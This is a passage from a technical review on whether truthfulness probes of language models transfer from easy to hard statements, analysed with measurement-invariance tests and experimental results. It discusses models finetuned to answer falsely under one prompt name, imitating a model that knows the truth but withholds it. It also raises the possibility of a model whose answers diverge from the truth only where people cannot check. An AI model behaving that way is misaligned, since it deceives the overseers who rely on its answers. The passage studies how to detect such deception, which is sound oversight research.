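| Hard, spread doubled | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 73% |

When the intercept rises by 1, the probe classifies half of all false hard statements as true, but AUROC within the hard group doesn't change. That AUROC therefore gives no evidence about scalar invariance. Pooling the two groups helps little, because the pooled AUROC would be 0.90, a drop that is easy to miss. The shift is clearer in comparisons across the groups, where AUROC falls to 0.76 for true easy statements against false hard ones and is 0.98 for true hard statements against false easy ones.

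AUROC is also the same whether the loading is weaker or the scores are noisier, and so is accuracy at this cut-off. But a score of 2 means an 88% chance of truth if the loading is weaker and 73% if the scores are noisier. Reporting the gap between the averages and the standard deviation separately would show which had happened. An unchanged AUROC doesn't show that the loadings are equal either. If k and σ both halve, as they would if all hard activations varied half as much, AUROC stays at 0.92 even though the metric test fails.

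### When the model is wrong about hard statements

A model's ignorance can look just like a metric failure. Suppose the score depends on what the model represents, which we write as m = +½ for "true" and −½ for "false", and that s = a + km + e holds equally for easy and hard statements. By construction, the probe is invariant. The model is right about each hard statement with probability p. Among the true ones, the average of m is then

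p × ½ + (1 − p) × (−½) = (2p − 1)/2

and among the false ones it is the negative of this. A researcher who groups the scores by label therefore finds a gap of

k_measured = (2p − 1)k

With p = 0.8, a loading of 2 appears to be 1.2, and with p = 0.5 it appears to be 0. If A is the AUROC the probe would have with a model that was always right, its AUROC against the labels is ½ + (2p − 1)(A − ½). With p = 0.8, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.75 and accuracy falls from 84% to 70%. Halving the loading would give almost the same results. A histogram of the scores would not distinguish the two cases, because two equal bell curves only two standard deviations apart merge into a single hump.

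Ignorance can also mimic a scalar failure if the model's error rate differs between true and false statements. Suppose the model correctly judges 90% of true hard statements but only 70% of false ones, perhaps because obscure falsehoods sound plausible. The measured loading is again 1.2, and the intercept rises by k(0.9 − 0.7)/2 = 0.2.

The obvious correction, dividing the measured loading by 2p − 1, requires an estimate of p. Taking that estimate from the model's stated answers assumes that those answers match what the model represents, an assumption researchers hoped a probe would let them avoid. The correction is also unstable when p is near a half. If a model answers 55 of 100 hard questions correctly, 2p − 1 is estimated at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10, so the true correction could plausibly be a factor of five or unbounded.

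Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, studied a similar division in the textbook formula that corrects a correlation for noise, which divides it by the square root of the product of two estimated reliabilities. When applied to two scores of how hard images were to learn, the formula gave impossible correlations, with absolute values above one, for 70 of 100 image classes. They also proved that estimating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs doesn't solve the problem. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then using the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval in the division. The same caution makes sense for 2p − 1, so the loading on hard questions is unknown when 2p − 1 can't be distinguished from zero.

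Activations may contain little information about truth for a probe to recover. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tried to predict from activations whether models' own answers were correct. The activations improved accuracy by at most about three percentage points over the best prediction from the prompt alone, a gain within the noise of the estimates. One of the prompt baselines combined the question's category, a rough guide to its difficulty, with other features of the prompt. The paper notes that a model need not represent how its output relates to the world. Because the paper tested small models on their own answers, its results are only indirect evidence about probes for supplied statements.

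### Ceiling probes and the transfer gap

When a probe trained on easy statements fails on hard ones, a ceiling probe helps to show whether the model lacks information about their truth or encodes it along a different direction. Researchers train the ceiling probe on labelled hard statements and test it on other hard statements, to measure how well a linear probe can tell true ones from false ones. Marks and Tegmark included an early version, a logistic regression fitted to each test dataset, which they called an oracle baseline. The transfer gap is the ceiling probe's AUROC on hard statements minus the easy-trained probe's AUROC on the same statements.

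If each entry in the two-entry example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the easy-trained probe, w = (1, 0), has an AUROC of 0.76 on the hard statements. A ceiling probe along (1, 2) reaches 0.94, so the transfer gap is 0.18 and the easy-trained probe's low score is not due to missing information. If instead the direction had stayed the same and the model had been wrong about a random fifth of the hard statements, both probes would score 0.75 and the gap would be zero.

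A small gap doesn't show why the ceiling is low, because ignorance, extra noise and a shorter λ_hard all lower it. The gap also gives no information about the intercept. In the second row of the table above, both probes would score 0.92 even though half the false statements passed the cut-off.

The ceiling may also be too high or too low. *Not One Belief* (2026) cautions that a probe can learn the task instead of revealing what the activations encode. Suppose someone makes false statements about obscure towns by swapping in the names of better-known countries. A ceiling probe could then score well by tracking how famous the country is, and the easy-trained probe would seem to have missed truth because it didn't track fame. Testing the ceiling probe on hard statements about a different topic would catch this mistake. Scarce data can make the ceiling too low. A few hundred hard statements are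 not many for fitting 4,096 weights, and an overfitted ceiling probe can even score below the easy-trained one.

None of this works for questions that experts can't answer, because, as Mallen and colleagues point out, these have no reliable labels.

### Why a probe's weights are not loadings

Metric invariance concerns loadings, so fitting one probe to easy statements and another to hard ones and comparing their weights does not test it. Weights specify how to combine the entries of x to predict truth, whereas loadings describe how the entries change with truth. Haufe and colleagues call weights filters and loadings patterns. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large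 in magnitude as the first's, although its loading on the brain signal is zero.

In a further example, the two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first entry depends on the class. The noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Linear discriminant analysis, the best possible classifier for such data, chooses weights proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Here that gives (1, 2), so the uninformative entry has twice the weight of the informative one. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds the same direction when both classes have the same covariance and data are unlimited.

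Suppose those activations came from easy statements, and that hard statements differed only in having a covariance of +0.30. The loadings would be (3, 0) for both groups, but the best weights for hard statements would be proportional to (1, −2), and their cosine with the weights for easy statements would be −0.6. Someone who compared only the weights would conclude that the truth direction had almost reversed.

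The change in noise would also create a transfer gap. With weights (1, 2), the loading on the score is 3 in both groups, but the standard deviation rises from 0.65 to 1.68 and AUROC falls from above 0.99 to 0.90. A ceiling probe would still score above 0.99. A difference-in-means probe would score 0.98 on both groups, because its weights don't depend on the noise. So neither unequal weights nor a transfer gap measured with logistic regression proves that the loadings are unequal.

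Marks and Tegmark's choice of probe fits this. They multiplied the difference in means by Σ⁻¹ to cancel noise when testing on new statements from the training dataset, but used the plain difference on other datasets, where the noise may differ.

The difference in means estimates λ_g, so comparing it between easy and hard statements is much closer to a metric test. Haufe and colleagues also show that multiplying the weights of any linear classifier by the covariance matrix of the data converts them into a pattern. In their 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, logistic-regression weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without regularisation and at 0.65 or 0.76 with it, while the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99.

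Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same trade-off in image-recognition networks. They added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and found each feature's true direction by comparing pairs of images with and without it. At every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, the classifier's weights separated the images better, but the difference in means lay closer to the true direction.

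The difference in means still includes everything that differs on average between a dataset's true and false statements, not only truth. If the true statements about famous cities also pair words that often occur together, λ_easy reflects word association as well as truth, and it may differ from λ_hard for that reason alone.

Another weakness of the cosine between λ_easy and λ_hard is that it depends on the units of the entries. For (2, 0) and (1, 2), the cosine is 0.45, but dividing the second entry of every activation by ten raises it to 0.98. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that two models with identical outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by such a change of coordinates. Adjusting a probe's weights to match leaves every score the same, so the score's loading, k_g = w·λ_g, is safer to compare than the angle.

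### Using several scores as items

The regression test can work with a single score because it uses the labels in place of the trait. Factor analysis of unlabelled statements needs more than one score, because a single score gives only one mean and one variance in each group, and the factor model has five unknowns: the intercept, the loading, the residual variance, and the mean and variance of the factor.

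With three scores, whose residuals are uncorrelated, and the factor's variance fixed at 1, the covariances between the scores determine the loadings. For example,

k₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃

where c₁₂ is the covariance of scores 1 and 2, and so on. But six variances and covariances then determine six unknowns, leaving nothing with which to check the model. Four scores provide ten for eight unknowns. That is the smallest number with which a one-factor model can fail to fit the covariances, as a configural test requires.

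Activations have thousands of entries that could serve as items, but the strongest factor they share may not be truth. In LLaMA-2-7B, Marks and Tegmark found that number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. Scores from probes trained to detect truth are better candidates, and researchers could get several by varying the layer, the method or the wording.

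Probes at different layers share errors because each layer modifies the vector from the layer below. Different methods applied to the same layer may share even more. Bao and colleagues fitted a support vector machine (which looks for the widest margin between the classes), a difference-in-means probe, logistic regression and a small neural network, and all four scores come from the same vector. For two linear probes with weights w₁ and w₂, the errors have covariance w₁ᵀΣw₂, but the basic factor model assumes this covariance is zero. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, the errors of the difference-in-means and discriminant probes correlate at 0.64. In a factor analysis, that agreement would be attributed to the common factor, which researchers might then interpret as truth.

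Different wordings of the same statement come closest to the items of a questionnaire. Li and Ni's results suggest that several would be necessary. When they estimated how hard benchmark questions were for language models, a single combination of instructions and answer order had a reliability of at most 0.65. Averaging K versions raises a reliability of ρ to

Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

so four versions would take 0.65 to 0.88. Probe scores may be more or less reliable than this.

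Some changes to a prompt produce an item that doesn't belong on the same scale. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt had no solved examples, but trailed it by 16.6 points when the prompt had two. They average results over different wordings but analyse settings such as the number of examples separately. They decide which changes to average over before seeing the data.

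A model's stated confidence is a possible item from outside the probes, but it probably isn't interchangeable with a linear probe for accuracy as a measure of one thing. *Not One Belief* reports Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction behind stated confidence is nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction. Scores along the two directions could still be correlated.

Whatever the choice, all the items come from one network. Li and Ni saw the effect of this in a simpler case, where the errors of two difficulty scores correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. They could compute the scores from different runs, but someone studying one particular language model has only one run.

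### Where the analogy strains

Researchers choose where to divide easy questions from hard ones, whereas groups such as men and women exist before anyone hands out a questionnaire. Replacing h in the regression with the difficulty measure itself would avoid that choice, but it would not solve a more serious problem. A dataset may have thousands of statements but often has only one contrast between easy and hard. Small towns, for example, differ from capitals in region and in the number of tokens in their names, as well as in how hard statements about them are to check. With only two groups, any of these differences could cause a change in k or a.

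The factor model also assumes that the trait is continuous, but labels have only two values. A straight line always fits two points, so the regression can't detect that scores rise unevenly with the construct. More seriously, the language model may represent hard statements less strongly. Suppose its representation t is +½ or −½ for easy statements and +0.3 or −0.3 for hard ones, always with the correct sign. If s = a + 2t in both groups, the gap falls from 2 to 1.2. The gap would fall by the same amount if the model were wrong a fifth of the time, but here it is never wrong, and equal values of t get equal scores. The labelled test would therefore indicate a metric failure even though the probe satisfies the definition of invariance on averages given earlier.

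Finally, residuals mean something different for a probe than for a person. A person may answer the same question differently on another day, but running the same model on the same text again normally gives the same activation. The spread σ comes from lasting differences between statements with the same truth value. Using more statements gives a better estimate of σ, but rerunning a single statement won't average it out.

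### The nearest existing tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full sequence of configural, metric and scalar tests for a truthfulness probe on easy and hard questions. The closest proposal is Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance*, part of an online framework for evaluating research on the internal workings of models. It applies the psychologists' factor model to "faithfulness" and compares tasks and sets of prompts. Faithfulness measures how well a small part of a network accounts for the behaviour of the whole.

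In practice, its main check is whether different parts keep the same rank order. It treats a rank correlation above 0.9 as strong invariance and as sufficient for comparing groups. That is too generous, because ranks, like AUROC, stay the same when an intercept shifts. The proposal does include a separate analysis of differential item functioning, which could detect such a shift. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* includes similar checks across model sizes and prompt templates. It counts a non-significant difference between templates as a pass, so a small enough sample will nearly always pass. Neither page lists difficulty among the groups to compare.

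*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested metric invariance in the answers of language models that stood in for human respondents on a 44-item Big Five personality questionnaire. When four models worked from demographic descriptions, loadings differed significantly between each pair of models on 16 to 22 of the items. The test used answers instead of activations and compared models instead of difficulty levels, so the result has no direct bearing on truthfulness probes. But it shows that metric invariance can fail on a large scale when the respondents are language models.

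Applying the labelled version of the test to a probe would take very little new work. Any experiment that reports AUROC on both the easy and hard groups has already computed the statements' scores, and the average scores of true and false statements in each group are enough to calculate both loadings and both intercepts.

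## Experiments that control how hard the questions are

Two experiments come close to testing a truthfulness probe on easy and hard versions of the same kind of question. Their results look contradictory, in large part because the two groups meant different things by "hard". Mallen and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) found that probes trained on easy questions still ranked true answers above false ones fairly well on hard questions. Poulis and colleagues (2026) found that similar probes did little better than guessing once the model had to count.

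### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and colleagues wanted to imitate a model that knows the right answer but can't be trusted to give it. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and finetuned eight open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which produced 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it named "Bob". Each dataset has its own fixed rule for Bob. For addition, the rule raises the first digit of the true sum by one, so 37 + 15 becomes 62. For whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the rule uses longitude, so Sydney counts as northern because it lies east of Greenwich.

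In the arithmetic sets, the easy and hard quarters are far apart in difficulty. The numbers in the additions range from 1 to 9,999 and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many fall between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 9,999. The smaller of the two numbers is about 3 or less in the easiest quarter of additions and about 100 or more in the hardest. For example, a probe might train on 5,230 + 3 and be tested on 5,230 + 417.

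Training on Alice's easy questions and testing on her hard ones changes only the difficulty, while training on all of Alice's questions and testing on all of Bob's changes only the name. The most demanding transfer, from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, changes both. It imitates a situation in which people can confirm that the model answers some questions truthfully but cannot check the others.

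A linear probe reads a single layer, and choosing that layer by its results on hard questions would undermine a test of whether the probe transfers to them. Mallen and colleagues therefore choose the layer using only questions of the kind the probe was trained on. They take the earliest layer whose AUROC is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer reaches 0.96, they take the first layer to reach 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.46 = 0.937. They prefer early layers because probes on late ones sometimes followed Bob's answers instead of the correct ones.

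### How much of the gap the probes recovered

To summarise each transfer, Mallen and colleagues report the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (AUROC − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and scored against the correct answers. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. Both probes read the model's last layer. A probe with a PGR of 0% tracks the truth as well as Bob's answers do, and one with a PGR of 100% tracks it as well as Alice's do.

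On hard questions, the floor averaged an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best of seven methods, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79 when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. The other supervised methods recovered between 60% and 72%.

The transfer gap was also small. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts reached about 0.86, about 0.07 higher than the easy-trained probe. The comparison is approximate because the two probes use activations from different layers.

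The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the results for logistic regression on contrast pairs.

| Task | What makes a question "hard" | PGR, all Alice to all Bob | PGR, easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | small population | 91% | 92% |
| Is the city its region's capital? | small population | 110% | −103% |
| Who wrote the book? | few Goodreads ratings | 154% | −276% |
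| Is the review positive or negative? | smaller models do badly | 92% | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | smaller models do badly | 98% | 86% |
| Science question with a passage to read | smaller models do badly | 77% | 40% |
| Addition | larger numbers | 92% | 81% |
| Subtraction | larger numbers | 94% | 49% |
| Multiplication | larger numbers | 90% | 88% |
| Addition modulo 113 | larger numbers | 71% | 73% |
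| Squaring | larger numbers | 80% | 75% |
| Average | | 89% | 75% |

Comparing the two columns separates the effect of the name from the effect of difficulty only roughly, because the floors and ceilings also differ between the columns. For reviews, the change of name accounts for the whole loss. For subtraction, a probe trained on everything works almost perfectly with Bob, so most of the loss comes from the difficulty. A cleaner test is to train probes on Alice's easy questions and test them on her hard ones. Mallen and colleagues report that training on easy questions alone made the probes only slightly worse in this test.

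The PGR values for capitals and authors are strange because PGR divides by the gap between floor and ceiling, which is very small for both. Bob's rule for capitals accepts the most populous city in a region, which is often the capital anyway. On hard capital questions the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, a gap of only 0.04, so a PGR of −103% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, which is a good result. For authors, the floor and ceiling both round to 0.64, and PGR values for the other methods range from 538% to −2,380%. Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs before dividing so that such values don't dominate the overall figure.

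A probe can also have a respectable PGR and still perform poorly. In modular addition, where the sum starts again from zero at 113, the floor on hard questions is 0.48 and the ceiling is only 0.60. Recovering 73% of that gap gives an AUROC of about 0.57, far below the 0.85 for capitals. The AUROCs and the ceiling are more informative than the PGR for deciding whether a probe works on hard questions.

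### What the easy and hard quarters compare

Population did not predict how well the finetuned models answered, though most of the other difficulty measures did so modestly. The stable result for hemispheres may therefore mean only that small towns were no harder for these models than large cities.

Mallen and colleagues measured the difficulty of reviews, sentence pairs and science questions by the average error of Pythia models. Six of the eight models they tested are also Pythia models. "Hard" in these tasks therefore means hard for the kind of model being probed, and the examples may not be hard for people.

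The easy-to-hard results had to exclude the twelfth dataset because every answer in its easiest quarter was "yes". The dataset asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and larger cities count as easier. Difficulty and truth can also be linked in less obvious ways. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found that predictors of whether a program is correct carried over between benchmarks largely by detecting problems on which the model tends to fail. The predictors were much weaker at ranking different programs for the same problem.

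Mallen and colleagues report that difference-in-means probes generalized better from easy to hard questions than ordinary classifiers did. The earlier example with changing noise suggests that we should expect this if the noise in the activations varies with difficulty. The results give this explanation some support. On single prompts, accuracy fell from 76% to 69% between the two transfers in the table for difference-in-means probes, and from 81% to 68% for logistic regression. But on contrast pairs, the two methods lost about the same amount (13 and 14 points).

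Unsupervised probes don't need labels, so they can learn from hard questions directly, but they did worse when their training data included them. Two methods were tested on Bob's hard questions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions and 15% when it learned from all the data. A related method, which takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, fell from 54% to 36%. One possible reason is that a more varied set of questions contains other strong contrasts besides the one between true and false, and an unsupervised method has no labels to identify the right one.

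Finetuning is the main reason for caution about these results. Training the models to give verdicts on each dataset before probing them may have created a common representation of the verdict for easy and hard items. Mallen and colleagues limited the changes by training only a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% (without the largest model, which they left out because of the cost). They also acknowledge that a model might never track the truth, even on easy questions, and might instead use a process whose answers differ from the truth only where people can't check. Their experiments do not test that case, because the models learned to give correct answers as Alice at every level of difficulty.

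### Easy training data for exam questions

Hase and colleagues reached an even more optimistic conclusion soon afterwards, without training models to lie. They asked how well a model answers hard questions after learning from easy ones, compared with learning from hard ones. Their main model was Llama-2-70b, and their measure, the supervision gap recovered, was

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

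Each term is accuracy on hard test questions, using easy training data ("Easy"), hard training data ("Hard") or no training examples ("Unsupervised"). When the training examples appeared in the prompt, the SGR was between 70% and 100% for school science, college science, general knowledge and mathematical word problems.

Several of these estimates are very uncertain. The SGR was 96% for school science questions sorted by grade, with a margin of 10 points. It was 97% for college questions, with a margin of 59 points, and 72% for general-knowledge questions that combine several facts, with a margin of 93 points. Neither of the last two differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. The uncertainty again comes from a small denominator. On the high-school and college science questions together, ten examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 48% to 57%, so there was little supervision gap to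 recover.

The model recovered less of the gap on college questions when the examples were easier. It recovered 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third-grade science.

Hase and colleagues also used linear probes. They fed the model a question with each answer in turn, joined the activations from the middle and last layers, and chose the answer with the highest score. They trained the probes on only 160 questions and used them to test whether money is better spent on easy labels than on hard ones. If hard labels cost twice as much, spending the same amount on easy labels usually led to higher accuracy on hard questions. For college science, easy labels were also the better choice when 10% of them were wrong, compared with 20% of the hard labels. Hase and colleagues describe prompting and finetuning, not probes, as the most effective methods.

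They suggest that easy data brings out what a model already knows "in a hardness-invariant way", possibly because training encourages the model to use the same representation of truth across levels of difficulty. Accuracy alone can't confirm this hypothesis, because a model could reach the same accuracy by using one representation for easy questions and another for hard ones. The researchers also couldn't rule out that their models had seen some of the test questions during training.

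There is another reason not to apply these experiments' results to probes when questions need many steps. On the general-knowledge and mathematics sets, the experiments mostly let the model write out its reasoning before it answered, so it could write down an intermediate result and read it back. But a truthfulness probe that scores a bare statement depends on what the model works out while reading that statement once.

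### Statements that need more steps

Poulis and colleagues tested that situation with two series of tasks, one about cities and one about arithmetic. They measured difficulty by the number of operations needed to check a statement. The sentences about cities in the table follow the paper's format, but some name different places. The last column gives the share of the variance in the layer 25 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that lies along the direction of a probe trained on the same task.

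| Task | What checking requires | Example of a true statement | Variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| F1 | one fact and a negation | The city of Osaka is not in Peru. | 13.6% |
| F2 | two facts | It is the case both that the city of Rome is in Italy and the city of Osaka is in Japan. | 29.3% |
| F3 | counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Japan: Osaka, Kyoto. | 3.3% |
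| F4 | counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Japan: Lima, Osaka, Cairo, Kyoto, Oslo. | 1.1% |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Japan and 1 in Peru: Lima, Osaka, Cairo, Kyoto, Boston, Oslo. | 1.1% |
| A1 | one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

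Each task has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. The city tasks all draw on the same knowledge of where cities are, so a failure on F4 can't be due to its places being more obscure. In the false equations, the stated answer is wrong by at most 10, so errors can't be spotted by their size alone.

Probes transferred well among the simple factual tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on F0 also worked well on negated sentences and on pairs of facts. It even worked on F3, probably because with only two cities the model can check whether both are in the country instead of counting. But the same probe did much worse on F4 and F5.

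Training on F3 didn't help. The probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while a ceiling probe trained on F4 itself reached 0.82, a transfer gap of 0.25. The activations therefore contained a good deal of linearly readable information about whether F4 statements were true, and the F3 probe missed most of it. It may have learned the shortcut of checking whether all the cities on the list match the country. That would be of little use on F4, where a statement about a list with two matches can be true or false depending on the number it gives.

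The arithmetic results look similar but are harder to interpret. A probe trained on A1 did well on new single operations, worse on A2 and worse still on A3. One trained on A2 stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on A3. However, there may have been little for any probe to detect on A3. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before the equation, even a probe trained on A3 had an AUROC of only 0.59 on new A3 equations. When even that probe does so poorly, we can't infer much about another probe's direction from its low score on A3.

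Truth becomes readable at a later layer for counting and arithmetic than for single facts. F3 behaves like the single facts here, which fits the idea that the model takes a shortcut. This difference in depth is a problem for the rule that Mallen and colleagues use to choose a layer. On F0, the rule would stop at or near layer 4, where the probe still ranks negated sentences backwards. A layer that works for easy statements may not yet contain the information needed for hard ones.

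### How secure the counting result is

Statements in the city series get longer as they get harder, and Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of length. One of their experiments makes length a less likely explanation for the low ceiling on F4. They varied the number of cities from two to five, each time training and testing a probe on the same task. AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, then changed little with four or five. If length were the cause, AUROC would probably have kept falling as cities were added. They did not run the same series for probes trained on one length and tested on another, so length remains a more plausible explanation for the transfer result.

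The ceiling of 0.82 could also mean that the model miscounts. If the model represented its own verdict perfectly but was right about only 82% of true statements and 82% of false ones, a perfect probe of that verdict would have an AUROC of 0.82. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's answers, so we can't tell from this experiment how often the model counted correctly. Miscounting can't explain the transfer gap, though, because the F3 probe would also have scored 0.82 if it had detected the same verdict equally well.

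Alternatively, the information may exist in a form that a linear probe can't use. Lugoloobi and colleagues give an example from the related problem of predicting whether a model's own answer will be correct. At the highest reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76. Poulis and colleagues used only linear classifiers on the last token, so information about truth on the hard tasks could be spread over several positions or encoded non-linearly.

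Probes had difficulty transferring to counting tasks in all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested. The models come from the Llama and Gemma families and have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether larger models or models trained to reason would behave the same way. Poulis and colleagues propose that task complexity also explains why, in earlier work by Bao and colleagues, probes transferred well to logical variations of simple statements but less well to general question-answering sets.

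### Why the two designs disagree

Their AUROCs are easier to compare after converting them into the distance between the average scores of true and false statements, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the formula given earlier for AUROC can be turned round:

k/σ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

The formula gives a separation of 1.14 for Mallen and colleagues' best probe, which was trained on easy questions, when it is tested on Bob's hard questions. It gives 1.54 for the probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts, so the easy-trained probe keeps about 74% of the available separation. The corresponding figures for the F3 probe on F4 are 0.25 and 1.29, so it keeps about 19%. The formula applies only loosely to the first pair of figures, because they come from averages over many models and tasks, but the difference between 74% and 19% is too large for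 that to matter much.

The most obvious explanation is that Mallen and colleagues' hard questions require the same computation as their easy ones. The model has to retrieve a book's author and compare names whether the book is famous or obscure. Going from F3 to F4 replaces a comparison with a count, and the model may store the result of a count differently. On this account, a probe can still work when the facts are rarer or the numbers larger, but not when the model has to do a new kind of computation.

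The results for individual tasks fit this only partly. Mallen and colleagues chose number size as a measure of difficulty because problems with more digits have more steps at which a model can go wrong. But the number of steps alone doesn't predict which probes fail. With training restricted to easy questions, subtraction had an AUROC of about 0.63 on Bob's hard questions, against a ceiling of 0.90. That shortfall of 0.27 is as large as the one from F3 to F4. The same restriction hardly affected multiplication.

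Finetuning is a second possible explanation for the disagreement. Mallen and colleagues finetuned each model to give one of two answers to every item in a dataset, easy or hard, which could lead it to represent its verdicts in a common format. Poulis and colleagues mostly presented a statement with no question, so the task didn't require the model to judge whether it was true. When they added instructions to judge correctness, the probes' directions changed and some transfers to simple facts improved, but transfer to the harder city tasks remained poor. Asking for a verdict is therefore not enough, though training a model to give one might be. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge all nine tasks and then repeating the transfers would show how much of the disagreement finetuning explains.

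### A later test with a much larger jump

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on very different tasks. In one, the model read a sequence of ten computer commands and had to judge whether it was suspicious. Some sequences ended by running a harmless stand-in for malware. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B version. An unsupervised probe reached 0.75 with the 8B version when half of its training sequences were safe.

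The success with the larger model shows that a large difference between tasks doesn't always prevent transfer. It doesn't contradict the result for counting, because the commands are written out and the model doesn't have to keep a running total. It also shows that conclusions from an 8-billion-parameter model may not apply to a model nine times larger.

In most of their experiments, they looked for ways good benchmark results could mislead. They gave Llama 3.1 8B math word problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and in some prompts added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered every method's accuracy, in most cases by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually by less than two. They suggest that the professor's opinion is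 more prominent in the model's activations than punctuation or tense, and so interferes more with reading the truth from them.

They found a similar problem with politicians' statements from a fact-checking site. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, the scores from the probe trained on easy statements agreed better with whether a statement was left-wing than with whether it was accurate. The training data could not have revealed this, because comparisons of numbers have no political leaning. A probe can seem to measure only truth on easy statements because those statements don't vary in the other properties it responds to.

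These experiments isolate difficulty less well than the two series built by Poulis and colleagues, because subject, format and length change along with difficulty. Canavan and colleagues also chose which layer to probe by how well an unsupervised method did on the word problems. That choice required labelled answers to the harder task, which would not be available for questions nobody can check.

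### Which invariance tests these results bear on

The results are most informative about configural invariance. The probes average an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, so they generally score true answers higher than false ones there, and this basic requirement holds for most of those tasks. It also holds when a probe moves from F0 to F2. It nearly fails between F3 and F4, because the activations separate true from false but the probe's scores barely do.

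These experiments give only indirect evidence about metric invariance. The drop from 1.29 to 0.25 standard deviations could come from noisier scores, a smaller gap between the averages, or both. The variances in the table provide a little more evidence. If the scores are bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.82 implies that truth accounts for about 30% of the variance along the F4 direction, or 0.3% of all the variance in the activations. For F0, where the probe is almost perfect, truth must account for most of the 17% of activation variance along that direction. Relative to the total spread of the activations, the distance between true and false statements is therefore about a seventh as large on F4 as on F0.

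This suggests that the loadings would differ even if the probe pointed in the ideal direction for each task. However, the total spread may differ between tasks, and the distance would also look smaller if the model often miscounted. The variance shares are limited evidence, because only 1% of A1's variance lies along the truth direction, yet a probe separates true from false single operations well.

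None of the main results can test scalar invariance, because neither an AUROC within the hard group nor a PGR calculated from it depends on the intercept. The exam-question probes can't detect an intercept shift either. They choose the highest-scoring answer to each question, so adding three points to all four scores doesn't change the choice. Subtracting the average training activation, as Poulis and colleagues do, doesn't solve this, because it sets the zero point for the easy statements but doesn't determine where the hard ones fall.

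In a separate experiment, Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions and used it to flag prompts on which the model's answers shouldn't be trusted. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of about 0.95. But they warn that choosing a cut-off could be difficult, because a detector fitted only to easy questions must also avoid flagging Alice's hard ones. An intercept shift between easy and hard questions would cause this difficulty.

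Canavan and colleagues used a measure that does respond to shifts in average scores. They mixed solutions to word problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer, and wanted a probe to give extreme scores to the former and middling scores to the latter. Their measure of relative confidence is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G stands for the scores of the mathematical solutions, P for those of the political opinions, and μ for the average of each. A value near 1 is best, and two identical distributions give 0.5. Every easy-trained or unsupervised method scored below 0.6, including some that ranked the mathematical solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. The measure doesn't isolate the intercept, though. If both sets have a variance of 1 and their averages differ by 2, it equals 0.25. It also equals 0.25 if the averages are the same and the political scores have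 a variance of 3.

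## Transfer between datasets and comparison of probe directions

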